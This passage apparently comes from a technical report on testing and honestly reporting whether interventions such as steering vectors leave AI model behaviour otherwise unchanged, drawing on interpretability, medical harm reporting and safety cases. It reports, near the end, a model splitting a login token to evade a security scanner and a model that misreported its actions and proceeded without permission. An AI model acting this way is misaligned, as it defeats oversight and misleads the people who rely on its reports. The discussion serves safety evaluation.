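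The last row of the table matters most for a claim of no side effects. When the forecast was used to flag a tenth of pairs, it caught only about twice the 10% of the largest effects that random flagging would catch. Flagging half of all pairs caught 62% to 69%, so a developer who tested only that half would miss about a third of the largest effects. A much cruder rule, ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors, found the largest effects more accurately, because the size of an effect depends mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes. However, a developer needs steering data from those other vectors to use this rule.

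Weaknesses in the judge that scored the training data also affect the forecast. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the study's standard for only four behaviours. Knowing more about the intermediate layers wouldn't have helped much. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and used the actual change in activations instead of the forecast change, the predictions improved modestly in one model and hardly at all in the others. Most of the error came from the probes, which were trained to recognise behaviours in ordinary text, while steering can produce activations unlike any in that text.

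A developer can use such a forecast to decide what to test first. If it predicts fewer handovers to human agents, the first few thousand questions should be ones that test handovers. A forecast of almost no change is too weak as evidence to replace testing.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

People who edit facts in models make a similar argument about layers instead of directions. If a fact is stored in particular layers, editing only those layers should change the fact and leave everything else unchanged. The ROME paper chose which layer to edit partly on these grounds, using a method called causal tracing.

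Causal tracing starts with a prompt the model completes correctly, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the name of the subject makes the model lose the answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activation at one place in the noisy run and measures how much of the probability returns:

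tracing effect = P(correct | noisy subject, restored activation) − P(correct | noisy subject)

A large effect means that the restored activation carries information about the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this by 0.1 percentage points. At the layer ROME normally uses, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

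ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on preserving neighbouring facts, the measure closest to side effects.

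They tentatively suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one can override what the model has gathered in others. They accept that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, but where to intervene turned out to be a different question. Their evidence comes from two older models and short factual prompts in English.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found a better way to locate facts than causal tracing and similar methods, which they call "output tracing" because these methods measure effects only on the final answer. In their tests, edits guided by output tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which supports Hase and colleagues' doubts. Guo, Syed and colleagues instead looked for the layers where the model first adds a fact to its representation of the subject.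 For example, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

They then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to change facts about athletes and facts from CounterFact. Fine-tuning only the lookup layers produced edits that carried over better to multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half would return. About 20% of the forgotten information came back after edits to the lookup layers, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by output tracing. The lookup edits also changed fewer neighbouring facts, though the researchers call that difference slight.

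Their results are good evidence that the choice of location matters, and that Hase and colleagues' finding doesn't extend to every method of choosing it. They are much weaker evidence that the chosen layers serve only the edited facts. Those layers also supply facts about athletes and other subjects that the edit should leave alone. To protect other facts, Guo and colleagues also trained the model to retain them and to predict ordinary text well. They did this for every version, so the comparison between locations is fair, but the training as well as the location helped preserve other knowledge. A developer can use localisation to choose between edits, but still needs to test what the chosen edit disturbs.

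### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to quantify how much the missing parts of an explanation might matter, though only for a very small model. They trained 151 one-layer models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

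The model has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can check them all. This proves the model's exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Checking every input is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by working out what the models do. Each model gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They could therefore check a much smaller set of cases instead of running every input, such as sequences with at most three different numbers, and use the worst results to bound the model's behavior on the rest.

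Whatever the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes to do as much harm as it possibly could. A mistaken explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee. It produces a low one. More exactly, the researchers write a program that computes a number b from the model's weights, and prove that for every model of this kind

b ≤ true accuracy

The table shows the result for three of their 102 proof strategies, averaged over the models.

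| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The middle proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than checking every input and loses less than 5 points, while the shortest loses almost 30. All three proofs describe the same models, so the loss comes entirely from the parts the explanation doesn't capture.

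Even a bound as loose as the one in the middle proof would be too weak to support a claim of no side effects. Suppose a developer modified one of these models and could prove only that its accuracy was at least 95.3%. Even if the modification had changed nothing, the proof would allow a drop of 4.6 points, more than the 2-point margin used earlier. The developer would need a proof about the difference between the original and modified models, in which the unexplained parts they share might largely cancel.

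Larger models make the problem worse because unexplained parts add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 units, and each of 30 layers has a small unexplained contribution that can shift that lead by 1 unit either way. If the contributions were independent, they would typically add up to about √30, or 5.5 units, and the answer would usually survive. A proof has to cover the case where all 30 point the wrong way, for a total of 30 units, so it can't guarantee the right answer. In a real network, later layers can also amplify earlier errors. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors, which have no structure they can exploit, as a key obstacle to using the method on bigger models.

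A proof also needs a formal definition of the behavior it covers, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "includes the safety warning that the question calls for." *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, where a better explanation gives a higher guarantee from a shorter proof. This test is valuable to researchers who study small models, and it is currently a more realistic use of compact proofs than certifying a deployed assistant. The paper also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

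### How much assurance can interpretability provide?

Some researchers hold that behavioural tests can never be enough for rare harms, and that assurance must come at least partly from inside the model. Their objection is hard to answer. As described earlier, it takes millions of clean answers to establish that a harm is very rare, and a sample can miss a behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger. Inspecting the weights wouldn't depend on finding the right prompt. Gross and colleagues present formal proofs as one route to safety for powerful systems, and aim for guarantees over a model's whole range of inputs.

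The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda is less optimistic. In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he expects interpretability to be a useful layer of protection but not a reliable one.

Nanda can accept everything the first group says about tests, because the limits of testing create a need for another kind of evidence but don't make interpretability good enough to provide it. The disagreement is over whether researchers will be able to show that something is absent from a model. This is harder than finding a component that links concision to missing warnings, because it requires an account of everything that could affect warnings rather than a good explanation of one part of the model. For language models, the evidence so far favours Nanda. Removing the known refusal direction from a vector left most of the vector's effect on jailbreaks, the forecast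 flagged fewer than a quarter of the largest side effects, and MNEME, the comparison of internal features described earlier, found only 63% of the subjects that had got worse.

An unreliable inspection of a model's internals can still be useful if it catches side effects that tests miss. Suppose a test battery misses 20% of serious side effects and an inspection misses 60%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 12%. They would still miss 20% if the inspection caught only side effects that the battery also catches.

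There is reason to expect the inspection and the test battery to miss some of the same side effects. Ong and colleagues trained the probes in their forecast on a language-model judge's scores on a fixed set of prompts. If the developer's battery uses the same judge and similar prompts, both will miss any side effect that the judge can't recognise. Methods that don't depend on such scores, such as causal tracing or a comparison of internal features, might fail more independently, but this has to be checked. A developer can do so by recording the inspection's predictions before running the battery, and later counting the customer-reported side effects that were in the predictions but not in the test results.

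## How should the claim be worded and reported?

Most people who hear about an intervention will read a sentence or two about it in a release note, not the tests behind it. Medical researchers have struggled to word such sentences for longer than AI developers have, because a drug trial has to report the drug's side effects as well as whether it works.

### What medicine asks of trial reports

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials that many medical journals endorse. Only one of the 22 items in its 2001 version dealt specifically with harms. *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials* (Ioannidis, Evans and colleagues, 2004) added ten recommendations. Under these, investigators should define the harms they looked for, explain how and when they looked, and give the number of people each figure is based on. They should also report how often each kind of harm occurred in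 each group, with serious harms listed separately.

The way investigators look for side effects can greatly change how many they find. Trials comparing newer anti-inflammatory drugs with older ones reported more than ten times as many ulcers as trials comparing the older drugs with a placebo. The newer drugs were easier on the stomach, but investigators in the newer trials examined participants regularly with an endoscope and used a more sensitive definition of an ulcer.

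Ioannidis and colleagues also list poor reporting practices, beginning with vague statements such as "the drug was generally well tolerated". That phrase could describe a trial in which few people were harmed, many had mild symptoms, or nobody asked participants about harms. They also object to the way authors use "safety", which should mean substantial evidence that harm is absent but often means only that the authors have no evidence of harm.

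In *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) updated the recommendations for reporting harms. They point out that "safe" may mean only that the investigators thought the benefits outweighed the harms. They also advise against "side effect", because patient representatives felt that the term played down harms. AI developers are unlikely to stop using the term, but they can define it and name the changes they looked for.

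The update added three items to the checklist: authors should explain how they identified harms they hadn't planned to measure, say which outcomes they left out and why, and report a zero when they saw no harm. For example, a heart-failure trial reported no cases of Fournier's gangrene, a rare and dangerous infection, in either of its two groups of about 3,100 patients each. Readers can work out from the zero and the group sizes that the true rate in each group could still be about 1 in 1,000.

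### Wording each of the three claims

"The steering vector has no side effects" is as vague as "generally well tolerated". The table shows what the developer of the concise assistant could write instead. In the last row, the vector is behind a gate meant to open only for simple questions.

| Reading | Sentence the evidence permits | Details that must accompany it | Stronger sentence it does not permit |
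|---|---|---|---|
| Battery claim | "On each of 20 listed behaviours, the concise assistant's score fell by less than 2 points, if at all (95% confidence)." | The behaviours and scoring rules; the prompts and their source; 2,750 questions per behaviour; the margin and when the developer set it; an interval for each behaviour; the judge's accuracy; the positive control's result | "The vector doesn't affect any other behaviour." |
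| Rate claim | "The concise assistant omits a safety warning that the unmodified one gives in at most 0.17% of answers to messages like September's (95% confidence)." | The rule for counting omissions; how the developer drew the sample; no omissions found in 3,000 pairs; the judge caught 80 of 100 planted omissions; the bound is one-sided and allows for the judge's misses | "The vector causes side effects in at most 0.17% of answers." |
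| Mechanistic claim | "When the gate is closed, the assistant computes its answer exactly as the unmodified one would. At most 0.4% of messages like September's are repair questions that open the gate (95% confidence)." | The code that adds the vector; the gate's rule and threshold; the gate opened on 6 repair questions in a random sample of 3,000 messages; the guarantee covers one answer at a time | "The gate prevents side effects on repair questions." |

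All three claims also need to include the exact model version, the vector's layer and strength, the system prompt, any other interventions active during the test, and the date. If the strength is missing, for example, a colleague may use the vector at twice the tested strength and assume that the claim still holds.

People are likely to repeat the sentences in the last column because they are shorter and sound better. The first extends a result on 20 behaviours to all behaviours, and the second applies a bound on one fault to every fault. The third leaves out the six repair questions that opened the gate. If the vector has no gate because the developer wants every answer to be shorter, current evidence does not support any mechanistic claim.

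The developer should also report the worst result. Suppose the largest drop in the battery was in how often answers include an example, which fell by 0.9 points (90% interval 0.2 to 1.6). The drop is within the margin, so the sentence in the table is correct, but "no behaviour got worse" would not be. Customers who rely on examples would want to know about the drop.

Krishnamachari similarly points out that "improves mean latency by 60%" could describe a consistent gain, one lucky run or an unrealistic test. His stronger version gives the number of runs and the range of conditions, and says where the advantage shrinks. *PRISM*, the study of interventions in models that use software tools, limits its claim about side effects in the same way. It tested interventions in several languages but checked ordinary tool use only in English, so it says that it hasn't established uniform safety across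 languages.

### Practices that mislead

Some steering researchers have urged their colleagues to report performance losses routinely. In their experience, steering often makes models worse, and many papers either don't measure this or measure it in ways that understate it. They suggest running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on well-written text. Both checks take little compute and should be standard, but they would miss most of the social and safety effects that other researchers have found.

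A developer can also run a reasonable test and then report it misleadingly. Suppose the test shows a change in accuracy of between −1.6 and +0.8 points. The result passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1, so a developer who sets the margin afterwards can decide whether the result passes. *PRISM* discloses that it set a margin after seeing the results and labels that check exploratory, so readers can give it less weight. Trial reports have a similar problem when authors list only harms that affected, for example, at least 5% of participants. Junqueira and colleagues say that authors often choose such cut-offs after the fact, and recommend not using them.

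Without an interval around an average, readers can't tell how large a loss the test could have missed. Even with an interval, an average can hide severe cases. Ioannidis and colleagues warn that the mean of a laboratory measurement may not reveal the extreme values that indicate severe toxicity, and Junqueira and colleagues warn against combining bleeding and bruising in one category. A developer who reports an average score for helpfulness should therefore also report how many answers were dangerously wrong.

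Another mistake is to tune the strength of the vector on the same prompts used later to test it for side effects. Suppose each of ten settings lowers accuracy by exactly 1 point, and the developer measures each change with a standard error of 0.75 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking setting will on average appear to raise accuracy by about 0.15 points. Using the same questions for every setting correlates the errors, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *PRISM* avoids the problem by choosing the strength on 17 scenarios and measuring the effects on 40 others. It also keeps related requests and their translations in the same group, so that the test doesn't contain rewordings of prompts used for tuning.

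Some drug trials introduce a related bias by giving all participants the drug before the trial starts and excluding those who react badly. Junqueira and colleagues ask authors to report these exclusions. A developer who removes "broken" prompts after seeing the vector fail on them should report that too.

Unreported searches are the hardest practice for readers to detect. If the vector lowers the score by 2 points and the margin is 2 points, it will wrongly pass a single test 5% of the time. A developer who keeps drawing new prompts until the vector passes has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. Developers can prevent this by listing the tests in advance and reporting every one, including those that failed. If the developer tried 40 vectors and tested only the chosen one on fresh prompts, the result is still valid, but readers need to know the prompts were fresh to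 see why.

### What existing standards already require

AI developers have no equivalent of CONSORT Harms for model interventions, but standards for reporting other evaluations cover much of the list. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They expect much of the standard to apply in other fields. The table compares STREAM with the details a claim of no side effects needs.

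| Detail | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether it is the one the developer released |
| Strength of the intervention | No specific criterion |
| Behaviours tested | The capability each test measures and why it matters |
| Prompts and their source | An example, and how the developer chose any subset of a longer test |
| Sample size | The number of questions and of runs |
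| Margin | Which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer set them beforehand |
| Interval or bound | A measure of uncertainty |
| Judge accuracy | Whether the developer checked an automated judge against people or another judge, and how well they agreed |
| Positive control | No specific criterion |
| Other active interventions | The safety measures active during testing |

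A developer who follows STREAM would therefore also have to report the strength of the intervention, the positive control and a comparison with the unmodified model. STREAM's criterion on judges is also too weak for a claim of no side effects. It gives full credit to a developer who didn't check the judge but briefly explains why, and an unchecked judge could miss side effects and make them look rarer than they are.

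STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for software engineering studies, requires a confidence interval and its confidence level for every main result, and also asks for the date and time of the test. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends publishing the exact rule that turns an answer into a score, and warns against treating a result from one phrasing of a prompt as a property of the model.

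Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assemble reports automatically from existing public records. They examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The cards leave out decisions made before a test, such as commitments to a protocol, which Reuel and colleagues leave to preregistration. A developer who used these cards would need to record the margin separately, with a date, to show that it was set before the results.

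### Is full reporting too costly for small changes?

A developer may adjust a system prompt several times a week, and no one will write pages of documentation each time. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that checklists demand a lot of attention and duplicate work, and that evaluators have rarely adopted such documentation widely. Medicine's experience is also discouraging. Junqueira and colleagues examined reviews covering 522 trials and found that compliance with individual items from the 2004 recommendations ranged from 9% to 69%, and that reporting had improved only slightly since the recommendations were published.

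However, a release note doesn't need every detail. The developer could write:

> Answers are now shorter. On our 20 standard checks in English, no score fell by 2 points or more (95% confidence). We haven't tested other languages.

The remaining details can go in a linked document that the developer writes once and updates when the checks change. Testing takes most of the work, and a developer who has done it already has the figures. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

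If the developer has done little testing, the note can be even shorter: "We read 50 answers and noticed no problems." If the 50 were a random sample and whoever read them would have recognised any side effect, this rules out only side effects that appear in more than about 6% of answers. Readers can see that the evidence is thin and decide whether it is enough for them.

The objection is a stronger argument against extensive testing than against honest wording. Running 55,000 questions through both assistants for every edit would be excessive, but even a small edit can need a lot of testing. Anthropic's length limit, described earlier, was only one line in a prompt. It makes more sense to base the amount of testing on what could go wrong for users than on the size of the edit.

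Some details, such as a list of successful jailbreaks, are unsuitable for publication because they would help attackers. STREAM allows a developer to withhold hazardous details if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, receives them and provides a statement for the report. The same arrangement would work for the part of a test battery that covers safeguards.

### When the claim lapses

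Test results can go out of date quickly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which proposes a checklist for studies of off-the-shelf models, notes that developers usually change model versions within weeks. A battery claim about the old version remains true of that version, but it no longer describes what customers use. The same vector may also have a different effect in the new version, because the model's activations may have changed.

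The gated version is partly protected from this. If the code still leaves the model unchanged whenever the gate is closed, that guarantee also holds for the new version, relative to the new unmodified model. But the gate reads the model's activations, so the developer has to measure again how often it opens on repair questions.

A rate claim no longer applies when the model is put to a new use, even if the model stays the same. If the shop starts selling power tools, messages like September's no longer represent what customers ask. Conversation length matters too, because a test of first answers doesn't cover the twentieth answer. Junqueira and colleagues describe a comparable mistake in a trial of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Heparin can cause a clotting disorder that develops 5 to 14 days after treatment begins, but the trial looked for it only on days 1 to 5 after surgery.

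The claim also stops applying when a developer adds another intervention, even if that intervention passed its own tests. Ioannidis and colleagues raise the same problem for drugs. Trials often enrol otherwise healthy people, but many patients in ordinary care take several drugs whose toxic effects may add up or reinforce one another. If a colleague adds a friendliness vector, the developer needs to retest the concise assistant with both vectors active.

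The claim should state these conditions, for example: "Valid for this model version, system prompt and vector strength, with no other vectors active." The developer can store those settings with the claim and have the release software withdraw the claim when any of them changes. That check won't detect a change in what customers ask, so someone also has to compare each month's messages with September's.

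## How can the claim serve in a safety case?

Suppose a company that sells household appliances uses the concise assistant, but approved the unmodified version last year on the basis of a safety case. Once the developer adds the concision vector, customers are using a model that nobody has approved. The developer could build a new safety case from scratch, but some of the old evidence took months to collect. A claim of no side effects can save part of that work, if the developer can show which parts of the old case remain valid under the claim.

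### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence such as test results or records of use, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases first came into formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. British regulations have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, and carmakers and healthcare organisations also use them. Developers often draw the argument as a diagram that runs from a top-level claim down through sub-claims to pieces of evidence. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn this way.

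Researchers began to adapt the idea to advanced AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. The proposal does not cover companies that build products on someone else's model, such as the appliance company. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has started a research programme on them.

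The argument, which connects the evidence to the claim, is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that omits it and rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence. The developer would make the same mistake by supporting the claim "the vector has no side effects" with only a table of test scores. The developer would also need to explain why the tests represent what customers ask, why the judge's verdicts are reliable and why a loss within the margin would still leave customers safe enough.

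### Which claims does the change disturb?

The developer can begin by listing the claims in the old case, then check whether the vector could make each claim false or its evidence out of date.

| Claim in the old case | Old evidence | Could the vector disturb it? | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives the safety warnings a question calls for | A random sample of answers | Yes, because a short answer may leave one out | A bound on the rate of new omissions |
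| It hands difficult problems to a human agent | Scores on a fixed list of cases | Yes, for the same reason | The same list again, with a margin |
| It refuses harmful requests, even with a jailbreak | Two weeks of attacks by outside experts | Yes, because steering for other traits has weakened refusals | New attacks, or a gate that limits where the vector acts |
| A filter stops dangerous repair advice | Tests on the unmodified assistant's answers | Yes, because the filter has seen only long answers | Dangerous advice planted in short answers |
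| No customer can see another customer's orders | The software releases only the logged-in customer's orders | No | A check that this code is the same |
| No refund above $50 goes out without staff approval | The refund system enforces the limit | No | A check that this code is the same |

The row about the filter is easy to miss because the claim concerns a safeguard that the developer hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a related concern. During training and again before deployment, the company evaluates what it calls monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes less may give a monitor less evidence of these problems.

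For some rows, the developer doesn't need a comparison with the unmodified assistant at all. A fresh sample of concise answers would bound the omission rate directly. The comparison is more useful when the old evidence would be expensive to replace, as with the experts' attacks or a year of use without injuries. It carries old evidence over to the new model through a simple inequality:

concise assistant's omission rate ≤ unmodified assistant's omission rate + share of pairs in which only the concise assistant omits the warning

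Suppose the old case showed that the unmodified assistant omits a needed warning in at most 1% of answers, and that the developer has bounded the new omissions at 0.17%. The concise assistant then omits a warning in at most 1.17% of answers, provided both figures describe the same population of messages. This is enough if the company tolerates 1.5%. If it tolerates only 1%, the old case left no room for any increase, and the developer needs better evidence about both the unmodified assistant and the vector.

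The company may also have no earlier safety case to build on. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which they could include in their own, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. A company without one has to establish the model's baseline safety itself, because showing that an intervention made the model no worse gives little assurance if the model's original safety is unknown.

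### Is "no worse than before" good enough?

Railway engineers have a principle called GAMAB (French for *globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be globally at least as good as the one it replaces. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. "Globally" refers to the total risk, so engineers may accept more risk in one part of the system if they reduce it by at least as much in another.

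A claim of no side effects is stricter than the railway principle in one respect. Suppose customers used to stop reading before they reached a warning in the sixth paragraph. The concise assistant could omit slightly more warnings and still leave customers safer, because they would read more of the ones it gave. The company could then justify the release under that principle, even though the vector had a side effect.

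In another respect, the claim is weaker. Passing a battery that allows a loss of up to 2 points on each of 20 behaviours doesn't show that total risk is no higher, because 20 small losses could add up to a serious one. To apply the railway principle, the developer has to estimate the harm from each loss and add up the results.

Small side effects can also accumulate over repeated updates. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, and each update can add as much as 0.17 points to the omission rate without failing its test, ten updates could add 1.7 points. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this biocreep. The developer can avoid it by keeping the approved version and comparing every later version with that.

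Feakins and colleagues also discuss a different requirement from British safety law, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for the risk should keep reducing it until further reduction would take effort or expense grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the developer could exempt repair questions from the vector with an hour's work, they would have to do so, however good the test results were without the exemption.

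A safety case can also include a known side effect. In an example by Feakins and colleagues, a developer trains a model on human feedback to make it refuse dangerous requests. Such training can make a model more sycophantic, and the person responsible may decide to accept that risk and record the decision. For the appliance company, recording that the assistant gives fewer examples in its answers would damage the safety case less than claiming no side effects and later being proved wrong.

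When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it judged the new model against the old one, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model had regressed in two areas, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Withholding a model for losses in two areas is stricter than the railway principle, which would allow gains elsewhere to make up for them. The same kind of comparison would work for a steering vector, though the update was a much larger change.

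### What each reading can support

A battery claim supports only the sub-claims that the developer tested. If the handover score fell by less than 2 points, and the old safety case would have held with a score 2 points lower, the handover claim still holds. The result does not support claims about jailbreaks, or about rare harms, which a 2-point margin is far too wide to exclude.

A rate claim can support a numerical target, but only for traffic like the sample. Suppose the company's target is at most one dangerous omission per million answers. The developer's 3,000 clean pairs gave a bound of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, so the evidence falls short of the target by a factor of about 1,000. Another few thousand pairs would still leave it far short.

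The developer can sometimes close such a gap by adding safeguards. Suppose a filter holds back answers that lack a needed warning, and a rule in the software then attaches a standard warning to answers about certain appliances. If the filter misses at most 1% of omissions, and the rule misses at most 10% of those that get past the filter, then

0.1% × 1% × 10% = 1 in a million

The developer can feasibly collect the evidence for this. If the filter catches all of 300 planted omissions, that supports the 1%, and if the rule catches all of 30, that supports the 10%. But the developer has to choose those 30 from omissions that the filter missed. If the filter and the rule both rely on the question naming the appliance, the rule may catch nothing that the filter misses, and the result is only 1 in 100,000. The planted omissions also have to resemble the real ones.

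A mechanistic claim can preserve more of the old safety case's evidence than other kinds of claim. When a gate keeps the vector off, the assistant computes its answer exactly as the approved model would, so all the old evidence still applies to that answer, including the experts' attacks and the year of safe use. The claim's premises also need evidence. The developer can read the code that adds the vector, and can check on a few thousand prompts that the token probabilities match the approved model's exactly when the vector is off. A claim that the concision direction affects nothing else in the model currently has no comparable support, given the doubts about interpretability described earlier.

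The readings also work in combination. The earlier sample showed that at most 0.4% of messages are repair questions that open the gate. If the developer collects 300 such questions from real traffic and finds no new omissions, at most 1% of answers to them contain one. Assuming that only repair questions call for warnings, new omissions then occur in at most

0.4% × 1% = 0.004% of answers, or 1 in 25,000

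This is 25 times better than the bound from 3,000 clean pairs but still 40 times short of the target. Such questions made up 1 in 500 messages in the sample, so the developer would have to run about 150,000 messages through the gate to find 300 of them. That is a few hours of traffic at a million answers a day, and the two assistants would need to answer only those 300.

### Combining confidence levels

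The bound of 1 in 25,000 depends on two limits, each with 95% confidence. Each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, and both hold with at least 90% confidence. With ten such limits, the guaranteed confidence that all of them hold falls to 50%.

The battery needed no such correction, because every behaviour had to pass its own test against a margin fixed in advance. Here the developer multiplies or adds limits calculated from the data, and an error in either limit can make the result too low.

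The developer can restore the lost confidence with fairly few extra clean pairs. Setting each of ten limits at 99.5% keeps them at 95% overall and takes about 5,300 pairs instead of 3,000. A bound ten times lower would take 30,000.

These calculations don't allow for a mistake that affects several results at once, such as a fault in a shared judge. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of side effects, and 8 of those 10 points come from wording that the shared judge never detects. About 8% of side effects would then get past both tests, instead of the 1% expected if the tests were independent. Adding a third test with the same judge would hardly help. Reports of injuries would be more independent evidence, as would a person's comparison of the answers with the appliance's manual.

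### What could defeat the argument?

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in a safety case might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind: "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Defeaters written this way give reviewers something definite to check. The table lists some for the concise assistant.

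| Reading | Sub-claim | It holds unless... | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | The handover score fell by less than 2 points | the developer chose the vector's strength on the same cases | Repeat the test on fresh cases |
| Battery | The same | another change released that week interacts with the vector | Test the finished deployment |
| Rate | The vector causes omissions in at most 0.17% of answers | the judge accepts "take care when opening" as a full warning | Plant weakened warnings as well as missing ones |
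| Rate | The same | customers start asking about more dangerous products | Track the mix of questions and bound each kind separately |
| Mechanistic | A closed gate changes nothing | the release also replaced the software that runs the model | Compare token probabilities with the old deployment |
| Mechanistic | At most 0.4% of messages are repair questions that open the gate | a model update has moved the activations that the gate reads | Measure the gate again after each update |

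Gohar and colleagues found that developers usually document defeaters poorly. They drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things to record about a defeater, and designed a card to hold them. For the judge's weakness, the card would record who noticed it and in which version, which claim it affects, how serious it is, the remedy, the risk that remains, and the event that should reopen the question. If the developer retrains the judge to reject weakened warnings, the remaining risk is that it accepts weakened wording nobody thought to plant, and a change of judge should reopen the question.

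The cards also record why the developer rejected a defeater, so a colleague who inherits the assistant two years later can check whether the reason still applies. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in only two case studies of physical systems and haven't tested them with users, so it isn't known whether they help teams find more faults.

### Release in stages

If the evidence still falls short of the target, the developer can limit how many customers use the model while gathering more evidence. Fortune (2025) describes staged deployment as releasing a model in stages and evaluating it along the way, often starting with a small group of internal testers.

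Suppose the company gives the concise assistant to 1% of its customers for two weeks, which amounts to 140,000 answers. If side effects occur at the highest rate consistent with the 3,000 pairs, there will be about 140, compared with 14,000 after a full release. The unmodified assistant can answer the same messages without customers seeing the results. If the judge finds no side effects in these 140,000 pairs, the upper bound on their rate falls to about 1 in 47,000, before allowing for side effects the judge misses or for several messages coming from one conversation. This sample also reflects current customers instead of September's.

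Waiting for complaints is a much weaker form of monitoring. If only 1 in 100 customers who receive an answer without a needed warning would notice and complain, two weeks without complaints rule out only omission rates above about 0.2%, which is a worse bound than the developer had before the release.

Collecting the 3 million clean pairs needed for a bound of one in a million would take 300 days at 1% of traffic but three days at full traffic. If the true rate were as high as 1 in 47,000, those three days would produce about 64 side effects. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the side effects are, and the company should decide before the release.

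OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release that exposed faults earlier evaluations hadn't covered. The company gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and monitored what it did. For example, the model split a login token into pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

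OpenAI gives no counts for the replay, so readers can't calculate a bound from it. It also notes that replaying a session doesn't always lead the model to the same action. The further training was itself an intervention, and OpenAI reports that it improved behaviour over long sessions but doesn't report a test for side effects elsewhere.

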